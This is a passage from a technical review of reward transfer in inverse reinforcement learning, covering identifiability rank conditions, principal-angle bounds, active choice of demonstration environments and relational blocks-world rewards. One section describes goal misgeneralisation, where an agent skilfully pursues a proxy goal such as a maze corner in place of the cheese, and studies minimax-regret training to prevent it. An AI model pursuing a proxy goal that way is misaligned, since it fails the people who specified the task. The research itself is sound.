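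A more common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. The arm then cannot get reward for the act of choosing the direct path. Fu and colleagues used this restriction in a method called AIRL, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's own. The classifier's score has the form $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ and $h$ are both learned. The $h$ terms absorb the shaping, and only $g$ is used in the new environment. In their transfer tests, planning with $g$ gave optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

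Restricting the reward to depend only on the state excludes tasks in which actions themselves matter, such as saving motor effort. It also works only under a condition on the dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. The expert gains nothing by choosing one action over another and acts at random, so a reward of −1 in state 1 explains its behaviour just as well.

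*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition under which one expert determines a state-only reward up to a constant. The matrix formed by subtracting each action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences must have rank $|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. In the two-state example, the differences are all zero, so the rank is 0 instead of the required 1.

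### Two experts in different environments

If the reward is unrestricted, demonstrations from a second environment can distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. In the worn gripper example, a demonstrator with the true reward would favour the detour, contrary to the shaped reward's prediction.

Rolland and colleagues work out when this is enough. Suppose two experts share a reward but act under transition matrices $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ with discounts $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Writing the reward in terms of each expert's policy and setting the two expressions equal gives, for every action $a$,

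$$(I-\gamma_1T^1_a)v^1 - (I-\gamma_2T^2_a)v^2 = \lambda\log\pi^2(a\mid\cdot) - \lambda\log\pi^1(a\mid\cdot)$$

The policies are known, so this is a linear system for the two value functions $v^1$ and $v^2$, with $2|S|$ unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. The experts determine everything else if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

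In words, no shaping term except a constant may be harmless in both environments.

This rank condition is often easy to satisfy. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition matrices with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was exactly the required 35 for all 100 random seeds. On a grid of 100 cells, observing one expert whose moves went astray with weight 0.2 and another with weight 0.4 was enough. Two experts with different discounts in the same grid were also enough.

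Some realistic environments never satisfy the condition. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, depends only on its own past. A bonus for sunny days, for example, adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it does not affect the experts' behaviour. For the same reason, getting the bonus wrong does no harm as long as the agent cannot influence the weather.

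A reward can transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts are enough for transfer to a given third environment if and only if an expert in that environment would add no information about the reward. They express this condition as another comparison of ranks. In a grid with 400 states, where each state includes a wind direction, four experts facing different wind distributions were never enough to identify the reward fully. Yet a policy planned from the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind distribution, and a fifth expert would have added no information about the reward.

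Their investment model gave a similar result. A firm with 400 possible states chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies outside its control. The matrix for two experts had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the reward still transferred to an environment where the random shocks to productivity were at least 15 times as large. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the two experts' demonstrations were enough to identify it exactly, though this result depends heavily on knowing the right features.

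### When two environments are nearly the same

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this can mislead by adding a second environment to their two-state example. In that environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, however small.

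But suppose β is 0.01. The expert prefers the other action in state 0 because it makes state 1 slightly more likely, but takes it only about 50.2% of the time. Under the opposite reward, the expert would take it about 49.8% of the time. An observer would need roughly 200,000 recorded choices in state 0 to distinguish this preference from an even split at two standard errors. With fewer, the learned reward could easily have the wrong sign.

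The mistake would show up as soon as the agent had real control. Suppose that in a third environment state 0 always leads to state 1, where the agent can stay or leave. If the agent starts in state 1 and we ignore the entropy bonus, the true reward makes it stay there, for a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.9. The opposite reward makes it leave whenever it can, which lowers its return under the true reward to about 5.3.

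Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with an angle. For each environment $P$, the harmless shaping terms form a subspace $U_P$ of the space of all rewards, like a plane in three-dimensional space. Principal angles measure how closely two such subspaces align. The first is always zero, because constants belong to both subspaces. The second, $\theta_2$, is zero if the subspaces share another direction and small if they nearly do.

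Suppose each expert's behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward. Then planning with that reward loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of true value in any environment with the same states and actions. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the form of the entropy bonus. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large, so the experts' environments should differ as much as possible.

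In practice the bound is very loose. For the usual entropy bonus, it contains a factor that grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a bonus of weight 1, that factor alone is about 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe a worst case, but their experiment supports the general pattern. They learned a reward from two experts on a grid, one facing a north wind and one an east wind, and tested it under a south wind and with the controls shifted. Transfer improved as stronger winds made the experts' environments less alike.

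One expert is enough for small changes. Here the relevant quantity is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, $\theta_{\max}$. The loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\}$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards. A small change in the transition probabilities makes $\theta_{\max}$ small, so a slightly worn gripper should do little damage. The two theorems pull in opposite directions: experts should come from dissimilar environments if the destination is unknown, whereas a lone expert should come from an environment as close to the destination as possible.

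### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A learner that can choose the demonstrator's environment can look for informative ones. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) showed how fast this search can be when the learner can choose any environment. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, and they set the reward of one reference state to zero. In every other state, the demonstrator can either stay for ever or move to the reference state and remain there. The learner adds a known bonus to each state. If it observes the demonstrator staying in a state, it learns that the state's hidden reward plus the bonus is at least zero.

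Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards in every state at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine them to within 0.001. Amin and colleagues also considered a learner that cannot choose its tasks and receives a demonstration only after it performs badly. With $d$ unknown reward weights, their algorithm makes on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes larger than $\varepsilon$, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

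Laboratories can often change a few settings of an environment, such as the friction of a surface or the mass of an object, but they cannot build arbitrary environments. Villin and colleagues assume a fixed list of environments in which the expert has the same reward, a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the learner picks an environment from the list, records the expert there, and re-estimates the weights from all the recordings so far.

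Their algorithm begins with a warm-up, in which it goes through the list in turn. After that, it always picks the environment with the largest information gain:

$$g_k(P) = \big\lVert H_k^{\dagger/2}\,H_P\,H_k^{\dagger/2}\big\rVert_2$$

The matrix $H_P$ measures how strongly the best behaviour in environment $P$ responds to small changes in the reward weights. $H_k$ is the sum of these matrices over the $k$ rounds so far, and the dagger denotes a generalised inverse. The gain $g_k(P)$ is therefore large when behaviour in $P$ depends on a combination of weights that the earlier recordings barely constrain. The performance gap in $P$ is at most about $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment, so the current estimate could also perform worst in these environments.

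The algorithm needs the warm-up because $H_P$ depends on the true reward, so it must have a reasonable estimate of that reward before it can calculate the gain. After $n$ rounds with $m$ recordings each, the worst gap on the list shrinks in proportion to $1/(nm)$, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of environments on the list, although a longer list requires a longer warm-up.

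For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second part:

$$\text{SubOpt}(\theta_n,P) = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right) + O\!\left(g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2\right)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the vector of learned weights, $d_U$ counts the independent combinations of weights that the listed environments together reveal, $d_\star$ is a similar count adjusted for noise, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the weights. The term $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much the best behaviour in $P$ depends on combinations of weights that none of the listed environments reveal. It does not depend on $n$ or $m$, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it, and the only way to do so is to put different environments on the list.

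Villin and colleagues tested this on the same random MDPs in which a cloned policy had beaten IRL from a single environment. Each list held ten environments. Rewards transfer poorly between every pair of environments on the "uniform" lists, while some pairs on the "arbitrary" lists are much more alike than others. The table gives each method's worst gap over the 1,000 unseen environments, in hundredths of a unit of value.

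| Method | Uniform list | Arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL (adversarial imitation) in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
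| RIME (one policy trained for robustness across environments) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

On the uniform lists, using all ten environments cuts IRL's gap from 18.18 to 3.15, and selecting environments adds little. Selection matters much more on the arbitrary lists, where taking each environment in turn barely beats a policy cloned in a single environment, because many of the demonstrations repeat information from earlier ones. Even the best method leaves a gap of 12.63 on these lists, probably partly because of the bias that further demonstrations cannot remove.

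Skipping the warm-up gave the best results, even though the guarantee depends on it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the rule may seek out unexplored environments first even without the warm-up. Skipping it also worked best in a test with 100 mazes of 49 cells each, where the expert earned rewards for reaching any of three goal cells and waiting there. Without the warm-up, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it went through the mazes in turn.

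The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. These mazes are useful for checking whether ordinary cells carry a hidden reward, because an expert who could not reach a goal would drift towards any that did. The expert wandered at random instead, which shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same. A solvable maze gives less evidence about this, since the expert heads for a goal and mostly ignores the other cells.

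In all these tests, the learner knew how random the expert's choices were. If the learner has the wrong model of the expert, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of that model's optimum.

### One source and one known target

Sometimes demonstrations are available from only one environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the target environment is known in advance. The learner also has recorded transitions from the target, but no rewards or expert demonstrations from it.

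One source cannot resolve the ambiguity, so Hao and colleagues assume a value for the average reward in each state under some reference policy, called an anchor. In a medical task, for instance, the analyst might specify the immediate reward of giving no treatment in every state. This assumption selects exactly one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. However, the analyst cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the anchor is right, because every anchor leads to a reward that explains them equally well.

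The obvious method estimates the reward from the source environment and then plans in the target as if the estimate were exact, so any error in fitting the source carries over into the target's values. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. To a first approximation, this cancels the effect of imperfect fitting in the source. It does not remove errors in the estimated transition probabilities, and the source data must still cover the situations the agent will meet in the target.

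Both methods were tested in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. In the setting with the least random target policy, solving the equations jointly reduced the squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the better estimates made little difference to the choice of treatment, and the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

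### Training levels that separate a goal from its proxy

A similar ambiguity arises for agents that learn by trial and error from a reward, without demonstrations. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then lead to almost the same behaviour. If the mouse later runs skilfully to the top-left corner when there is no cheese there, this is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing the wrong goal.

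Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a maze or other training situation a level. A level distinguishes the true goal from the proxy if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount $C$. Ordinary training maximises average reward over levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 0.5% of levels distinguish the goals, a policy that ignores the cheese can lose at most 0.005 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well end with such a policy. If every level in deployment distinguishes the goals, the same policy can lose more than $C$.

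The alternative is to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, in the levels where it is greatest. With $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the expected regret of policy π over a distribution of levels Λ, the minimax expected regret objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best under every distribution of the available levels. The proof is short when the agent can see which level it is in, because some policy is then optimal in every level and has zero regret. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, including in deployment.

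The regret-based methods tested keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on those. In the cheese mazes, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of them. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest one also edited stored levels to create new ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It performed well at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

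Estimating regret from experience was less reliable. In a harder task, where the mouse collected keys to open chests, the level-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When no training level distinguished the goals, the methods failed unless level editing could create one that did.

This resembles the search for informative environments in IRL, since both look for situations in which rival goals lead to different behaviour. But these agents receive a reliable reward in every level, including the rare ones, so the training process can measure regret and correct a mouse that runs to the wrong place. A learner with only demonstrations has no such signal, so it must estimate where its reward might fail, as the environment-design method in Villin and colleagues' comparison does, and then ask the expert.

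### The same states throughout

All the transfer theorems for IRL compare environments with the same states and actions. The rank condition places their transition matrices side by side, and principal angles compare subspaces of a single reward space. A change in what causes what fits this framework only if the old states and actions can describe it. For example, they may be able to describe a robot gaining control of a lamp that used to switch itself on and off. The theory is then useful for identifying that the learned reward may not transfer, because the old demonstrations never showed whether the demonstrator cared about the light.

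Adding a fifth block creates new arrangements, so the two sets of transition matrices have different sizes and the angle between them is undefined. A reward learned from four blocks can apply to five only if its features are also defined for five. Even then, the demonstrations may not be enough to determine which reward is right, because "build one tower" and "build a tower of four" both fit every demonstration with four blocks.

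## How can a learned reward apply to a world with more or different objects?

A reward stored as one number per arrangement of blocks is undefined once a block is added, and a weighted sum of grounded features is only slightly better. Suppose the task is to take apart any towers so that every block rests on the floor, which Munzer, Piot and colleagues (2015) call "unstack" in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*.

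With four blocks there are 16 possible facts of the form on(x, y), because each block can rest on any of the other three or on the floor. An IRL algorithm might give a weight of 1 to on(a, floor), on(b, floor), on(c, floor) and on(d, floor), and 0 to the rest, which is a correct reward for unstacking four blocks. A fifth block, e, adds nine new facts that have no weights. If the designer sets those weights to 0, then once the other four blocks are on the floor, the reward is 4 whether e is on top of a or on the floor, so taking e down doesn't increase it.

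### Relational MDPs

*Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) addresses the same difficulty for plans in a war game, where each scenario has its own units and therefore its own states and actions. Its solution is a relational MDP, a template for a family of MDPs. The template defines classes of objects, such as footmen and enemies, and the possible links between objects. Each class has its own properties, transition probabilities and reward. Specifying which objects exist and how they are linked produces an ordinary MDP.

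The total reward is a sum over the objects present:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{C}\ \sum_{o \in C} R_C(s_o, a_o)$$

Here $C$ runs over the classes, and $s_o$ and $a_o$ are the state and action of object $o$. If a dead enemy is worth 10, three are worth 30. For unstacking, each object in the class "block" could earn a reward of 1 for resting on the floor. This rule also applies to a new block e, so leaving it on block a scores 4 and putting it on the floor scores 5.

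The transition probabilities need a similar method because an object can have any number of links. In the war game, the chance that a barracks is finished depends on the number of peasants building it, so the same rule applies to two peasants or nine. A new class of object is harder to handle because someone has to add its properties, dynamics and reward to the template.

Guestrin and colleagues wrote the rewards by hand and learned values for each class of object from a sample of worlds. They proved that a polynomial number of sampled worlds is enough to come close to the best class-based values for the whole family of worlds. In their experiments, the plans worked in significantly larger worlds almost as well as plans made for each world separately.

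Adding up rewards for single objects cannot directly express an all-or-nothing goal, such as a reward of 1 only when every block is in one tower. Munzer and colleagues use a more flexible logical representation, which they trace to *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001). A state is the set of all facts true in it, and the reward can depend on any pattern among them. In their blocks world, facts take forms such as on(X, Y) and clear(X), which means that no object lies on block X. The actions are move(X, Y) and wait.

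*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home* (2014) addressed rewards for rooms where objects appear and disappear. It predates the method that Munzer and colleagues describe as the first IRL algorithm for relational domains. The 2014 method represents a room as chains of related objects and adds or removes chains as the contents change. The reward is still a weighted sum of basis functions, and an object that fits no existing cluster may need a new one.

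### Recovering a relational reward

Many IRL algorithms solve an MDP again each time they adjust the reward. Munzer and colleagues avoid this by extending a method from *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013). That method replaces the repeated planning with two ordinary prediction problems. The relational version has four steps.

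1. Fit a classifier that predicts the expert's action in each state. It gives every action a score $q(s,a)$ and predicts the action with the highest score. The classifier consists of ten relational decision trees, whose tests contain variables, such as "some block X rests on some block Y".
2. Treat the scores as long-run action values. An optimal planner chooses the action with the highest value, just as the classifier chooses the one with the highest score. An action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, so the reward is

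$$R(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_b q(s',b)$$

3. Add a number $t(s)$ to every score in state $s$, chosen to make the rewards as simple as possible. This is a form of potential shaping, so it preserves the ranking of actions. The measure of simplicity is the entropy of the reward values, which is low when most of the values are the same.
4. Fit one relational regression tree to the resulting rewards. The tree's tests can count objects as well as match patterns.

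If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner computes $q(s,a) - \gamma\max_b q(s',b)$ for each recorded transition. It needs some transitions from random behaviour as well as from the demonstrations, because an expert rarely shows where bad moves lead.

The third step can change what is rewarded. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the classifier gives the expert's action a score of 2 and the alternative a score of 1, both when one block is loose and when the tower is finished. The last column shows the rewards after adding 10/9 to both scores for the finished tower.

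| State | Action | Score | Reward from the scores | Reward after reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block loose | Put it on the tower | 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| One block loose | Wait | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Tower finished | Wait | 2 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Tower finished | Take the top block off | 1 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

The original reward is higher for whatever the expert would do, so maximising it amounts to cloning the expert. After reshaping, the reward depends only on whether the tower is finished. Both versions have two values, and the entropy criterion ranks higher the one that splits the data less evenly. Finished towers are fairly rare among random states, which favours the reshaped version, but the criterion does not guarantee that the search will find such a reward.

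### Two rewards for unstacking

Munzer and colleagues tested the method on unstacking and on "stack", where the true reward is 1 when all the blocks form one tower and 0 otherwise. They chose 15 demonstrations and 300 random transitions after some tests of dataset size. They repeated each experiment 100 times and compared the true reward earned by the learned policy with the expert's. Reshaping improved performance at every dataset size they tried.

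The stacking reward transferred to different numbers of blocks with almost no loss. One learned tree gives its highest reward for waiting when exactly one block is clear, which is true of a single tower of any height.

Unstacking went clearly worse when all the demonstrations had the same number of blocks, whether four, five or six. The learned trees usually contained one of two rewards. With four blocks in training, one reward was high when four blocks were clear, and the other was high when no block rested on another. In a four-block world, both conditions describe the same single arrangement. The table shows what happens when the number of blocks changes.

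| Blocks in the world | Possible arrangements | Arrangements with exactly four clear blocks | Arrangements with no block on a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 501 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 | 4,051 | 300 | 1 |
| 15 | about 6.6 × 10¹³ | about 2.0 × 10¹³ | 1 |

With five blocks, a planner rewarded for exactly four clear blocks will leave one block on top of another. If all five start on the floor, it will pick one up and stack it. With three blocks it can never get the reward, and with 15 blocks about 30% of all arrangements meet the condition.

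"Exactly four blocks are clear" is a lifted statement because it names no particular block. It still fails to generalise, because the number four came from the training world. A relational language can express the right reward, but the learner still has to choose that reward over others that fit the demonstrations equally well.

The two unstacking rewards assign the same number to every four-block state, so they count as a single reward under the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues. More four-block demonstrations therefore can't help choose between them. Changing the slip probability doesn't help either, although a second set of probabilities often separates a true reward from a shaped one. The demonstrations have to include a different number of blocks.

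Munzer and colleagues therefore mixed demonstrations with four and five blocks. An expert with five blocks does not stop when four are clear, so the simple counting rule no longer fits. The reward learned from the mixture transferred to six blocks. In principle, a tree could still check the number of blocks first, then require four clear blocks if there are four and five if there are five, which would fail at six. But that rule takes more tests than "no block rests on a block", so a small tree is unlikely to contain it.

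Similar mistakes can arise when a program lifts a goal that someone has stated using named objects. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) replaces the names with variables. The goal "a on b, and b on c" describes one tower of three blocks. If the program uses separate variables for the two mentions of b, the goal becomes "X on Y, and Z on W", which two towers of two blocks satisfy. The 2025 method therefore records which facts share an object and requires variables to stand for distinct objects where the original goal named distinct objects.

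Numerical rewards have their own version of the problem. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) learns a reward feature for a robot arm by giving each object $o$ a score $g(r_o)$, where $r_o$ describes the object's properties and its position relative to the robot's hand. It then pools the scores:

$$\phi(x) = \text{softplus}\Big(\tau\log\sum_{o}\exp\big(g(r_o(x))/\tau\big)\Big)$$

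The softplus function keeps the result positive, and a further step scales it to between 0 and 1. This feature accepts any number of objects in any order, but its value can still depend on how many there are. Ten objects with equal scores raise the quantity inside the softplus by $\tau\log 10$ compared with one object, or about 1.15 at the experiments' setting of τ = 0.5. Whether this increase is right depends on the task. It may be right for hot cups, since ten may be worse than one, but the number of irrelevant objects should make no difference.

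This design can also work for new kinds of object if they share properties with old ones. For example, a learned aversion to moving near fragile objects could apply to a fragile object of a new type. But the designer labels the properties by hand, and each object's type comes from a fixed list of types such as laptop, cup and vase.

### From five blocks to fifteen

With 15 blocks, Munzer and colleagues could no longer compare policies by solving the whole MDP, so they sampled 1,000 states and checked whether every action that was best under the learned reward was also one of the expert's best actions. To save computation, they valued each action as if the expert took over afterwards. This method detects a bad first action but can miss mistakes that build up over a longer plan.

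Learning directly in the 15-block world gave mediocre rewards, even with 1,000 random transitions instead of 300. For stacking, agreement with the expert was at most about 85%, and the classifier reached only about 80%. For unstacking, the classifier was perfect, but the learned reward was right in only about 85% of states.

Learning from a mixture of four- and five-block demonstrations worked much better. With a reward tree limited to a depth of two, agreement in the 15-block world was over 98% for both tasks. The depth limit helps because a shallow tree can't fit many accidental details of the training worlds. The limit hurt when the learner trained directly on 15 blocks, because the classifier's poor scores made the pruned tree lose important parts of the reward.

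They also gave the transferred rewards to Prost, a planner that searches only part of the state space. For each task, they ran ten plans from random starting states with each of ten learned rewards. A plan succeeded if it reached the goal and stayed there for at least four steps within the first 40. More than 95% of the plans succeeded on each task. This is stronger evidence than the agreement score, because the planner had to reach the goal without the expert's help.

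### Copying with relational rules

Policies can also use relations. *Imitation Learning in Relational Domains* (Natarajan, Joshi and colleagues, 2011) presents TBRIL, a method that learns such a policy from demonstrations without estimating a reward. TBRIL starts by giving every action the same probability, then corrects the policy over a number of rounds, typically 20. In each round, it fits a small relational tree to a target for each action and adds the tree to the earlier ones. The target for the expert's recorded action is one minus its current probability, so a probability of 0.3 gives a target of +0.7. The target for an action the expert did not take is minus its current probability.

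One of Natarajan and colleagues' tasks was to break up every tower of more than three blocks. The expert moves any clear block with at least three blocks beneath it to the floor, and does nothing if there is none. They trained on worlds with 5 to 15 blocks and tested on worlds with 25. With 25 blocks, a policy without variables would have to cover 303,600 possible towers of four named blocks. The relational method copied the expert much better than the same kind of boosting without relations, whose score never exceeded 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

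Some researchers argue that copying demonstrations is often easier than learning a reward and planning with it. In chess, for example, copying a few good opening moves is far easier than calculating which opening gives the best chance of winning.

Munzer and colleagues used their own version of TBRIL as the classifier in their first step, so the two methods can be compared closely. When only the number of blocks changed, the learned reward did no better than the copied policy. The transfer therefore came from the relational language, since both methods used it and only one estimated a reward.

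*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) takes relational copying much further with a robot-learning system called BISON. The system works backwards through each demonstration to find what had to be true before each action for the remaining actions to reach the goal. It then replaces the objects' names with variables. One resulting rule is that a robot holding an object at the object's target location should put it down. A small neural network, trained on the same demonstrations, carries out the movements.

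Chen and colleagues trained BISON in each of eight simulated environments on 200 demonstrations with three objects, then tested it with one to ten objects. It succeeded in 79% of episodes on average, and its failures often came from the movements. When the movements were left out, its rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, while a standard planner had trouble with a few hundred.

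They also prove that a finite set of demonstrations can be enough to produce rules for any number of objects. The theorem requires that the parts of the goal can be achieved independently in any order, and that a policy of limited size can achieve each part. Delivering parcels to separate addresses meets these conditions, but building a tower in a specified order does not, because the robot cannot put c on b and then move b onto a without first taking c off. BISON also receives each task's goal, the relations and the action rules, so it learns how to reach a stated goal and does not have to infer one.

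### When one block cannot move

The advantage of the learned reward appeared when Munzer and colleagues changed what the actions could do. The agent first practised stacking by trial and error with the learned reward, starting from the classifier's scores. After 50,000 interactions, the researchers made one block immovable, so the agent could build a single tower only on top of that block.

Suppose the immovable block, a, stands alone next to a tower of the other four. The old policy would finish the task in one move by putting a on the tower, but that move is now impossible. The agent must move the tower's blocks onto a one at a time, starting from the top, which takes four moves. "Exactly one block is clear" still describes the goal, but the old policy no longer reaches it.

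After the change, the agent with the learned reward recovered a satisfactory policy, while the copied policy's performance stayed low. A reward tree of depth two did better than a deeper one, perhaps because the deeper tree also included preferences about particular moves. For example, one stacking tree penalised putting blocks on the floor, which may discourage the agent from doing so even when it needs to.

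The reward learner had an advantage in this comparison because it could keep practising in the changed world while the copied policy stayed fixed. If the copier had received new demonstrations with the immovable block, it might well have recovered too. But a fixed policy has no measure of success to practise against. The experiment supports learning a reward when the agent can practise or replan after the change and new demonstrations are unavailable or hard to obtain.

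### When a reward is worth estimating

Three members of the same group had already studied this trade-off without relations. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, proved a bound on the loss from copying. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, its expected loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,\lVert R\rVert_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

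where $\lVert R\rVert_\infty$ is the size of the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a 1% error rate, that is a loss of at most 2 out of a possible 10. The comparable bound for an IRL method has further sources of error, so the theory gave no reason to estimate a reward. But it covered only environments that stay the same.

Piot and colleagues compared copying with IRL on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 50 to 100 states. Given enough data, copying did better when every state and action had its own random reward. IRL did better when only a few actions earned a reward or when the reward depended only on the state. They suggest that when rewards are everywhere, an action's immediate consequences matter most, so an occasional wrong choice does little harm, whereas when rewards are sparse, one wrong choice can lead the agent away from all of them.

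They then changed the transition probabilities 50 times in each MDP, without changing which states each action could lead to. With enough data, IRL's plans for two of the three kinds of reward beat even a perfect copy of the expert's original policy. Copying remained better for the third kind, the scattered rewards, because the best policy hardly changed. This may help explain why cloning beat single-environment IRL in the tests by Villin and colleagues, which also had little simple structure to learn.

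Estimating a reward adds a fitting step and usually requires extra transitions, and the agent must plan or practise again in each new world. This extra work helps little if a copied rule already applies to the new objects, as in the tests that changed only the number of blocks. It is worthwhile when the goal is simple and stays the same but the best way to reach it changes.

### Relational goals with memory

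The reward trees of Munzer and colleagues are Markovian. *FORM* (2025) adds memory by using reward machines, with transitions written in first-order logic. A transition can therefore depend on one statement about all objects of some kind, instead of a separate label for each object. These machines and their policies transferred to scenarios with more objects more easily than machines without variables did. *FORM* learns its machines alongside a reinforcement-learning policy, whereas Xie and colleagues set out to use demonstrations alone to learn an objective that is lifted and sensitive to order.

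## Can one learned objective survive both kinds of change?

A reward with memory can still work when probabilities change, and a lifted reward can apply to new objects. Xie and colleagues tried to handle both kinds of change with a single ranking of states. The ranking uses concepts with variables, such as "all the torches picked", so it applies to any number of torches. A plan scores well if it keeps moving up the ranking, so the order of its states matters. They call the problem generalised inverse planning and their method maximum entropy inverse planning (MEIP).

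### A task as an ordering of states

In their formal setup, a planning domain contains only what stays the same across environments: a set of actions and a set of fluents, which are functions whose values can vary over time. For clothes, one fluent gives the length of an edge and another indicates whether two edges are parallel. A planning problem adds what can change, which includes the entities, the transition probabilities, a reward and a distribution over starting states. Folding a certain T-shirt is one problem, and folding a certain hoodie is another in the same domain.

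A planning task consists of a domain and a partial order $\prec$ that ranks some states above others. The task includes no entities, probabilities or numerical reward, so it can stay the same when these change. Xie and colleagues prefer an ordering to a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, because a policy may not carry over when there are infinitely many possible actions, such as the lines along which someone could fold a shirt. With an ordering, the planner can use any action that leads to a higher-ranked state.

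A partial order can leave pairs of states unranked. For example, a shirt with only the left sleeve folded is neither ahead of nor behind one with only the right sleeve folded. MEIP represents the order by a function $g$ that gives every state a number, so it ranks all pairs, including these. The extra rankings do no harm here, because folds are irreversible and no single plan passes through both of those shirt states.

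### Scoring a plan by its order

To score a plan, MEIP uses Kendall's τ, a standard statistic for agreement between two rankings. It takes every pair of states in the plan and subtracts the share in which the later state ranks lower from the share in which it ranks higher. For a plan ζ with $m$ states,

$$\tau(\zeta) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j<k}\operatorname{sgn}\big(g(s_k)-g(s_j)\big)$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie. The score runs from −1 to 1.

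Folding both sleeves and then the body gives four states, counting the flat shirt, and six pairs of states. If every fold moves the shirt up the ranking, τ is 1. Now suppose $g$ ranks the flat shirt above any shirt with a folded body and a sleeve sticking out. Someone who folds the body first passes through two such states before reaching the same final square. The later state then ranks lower in two of the six pairs and higher in the other four, so τ is 1/3.

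τ depends only on the direction of each change, so a plan that improves the shirt a little at every step has a τ of 1 even if the result is poor. A plan that stops after one good fold also has a τ of 1. The planner therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop, and the ranking has to place bad results below earlier states in the plan.

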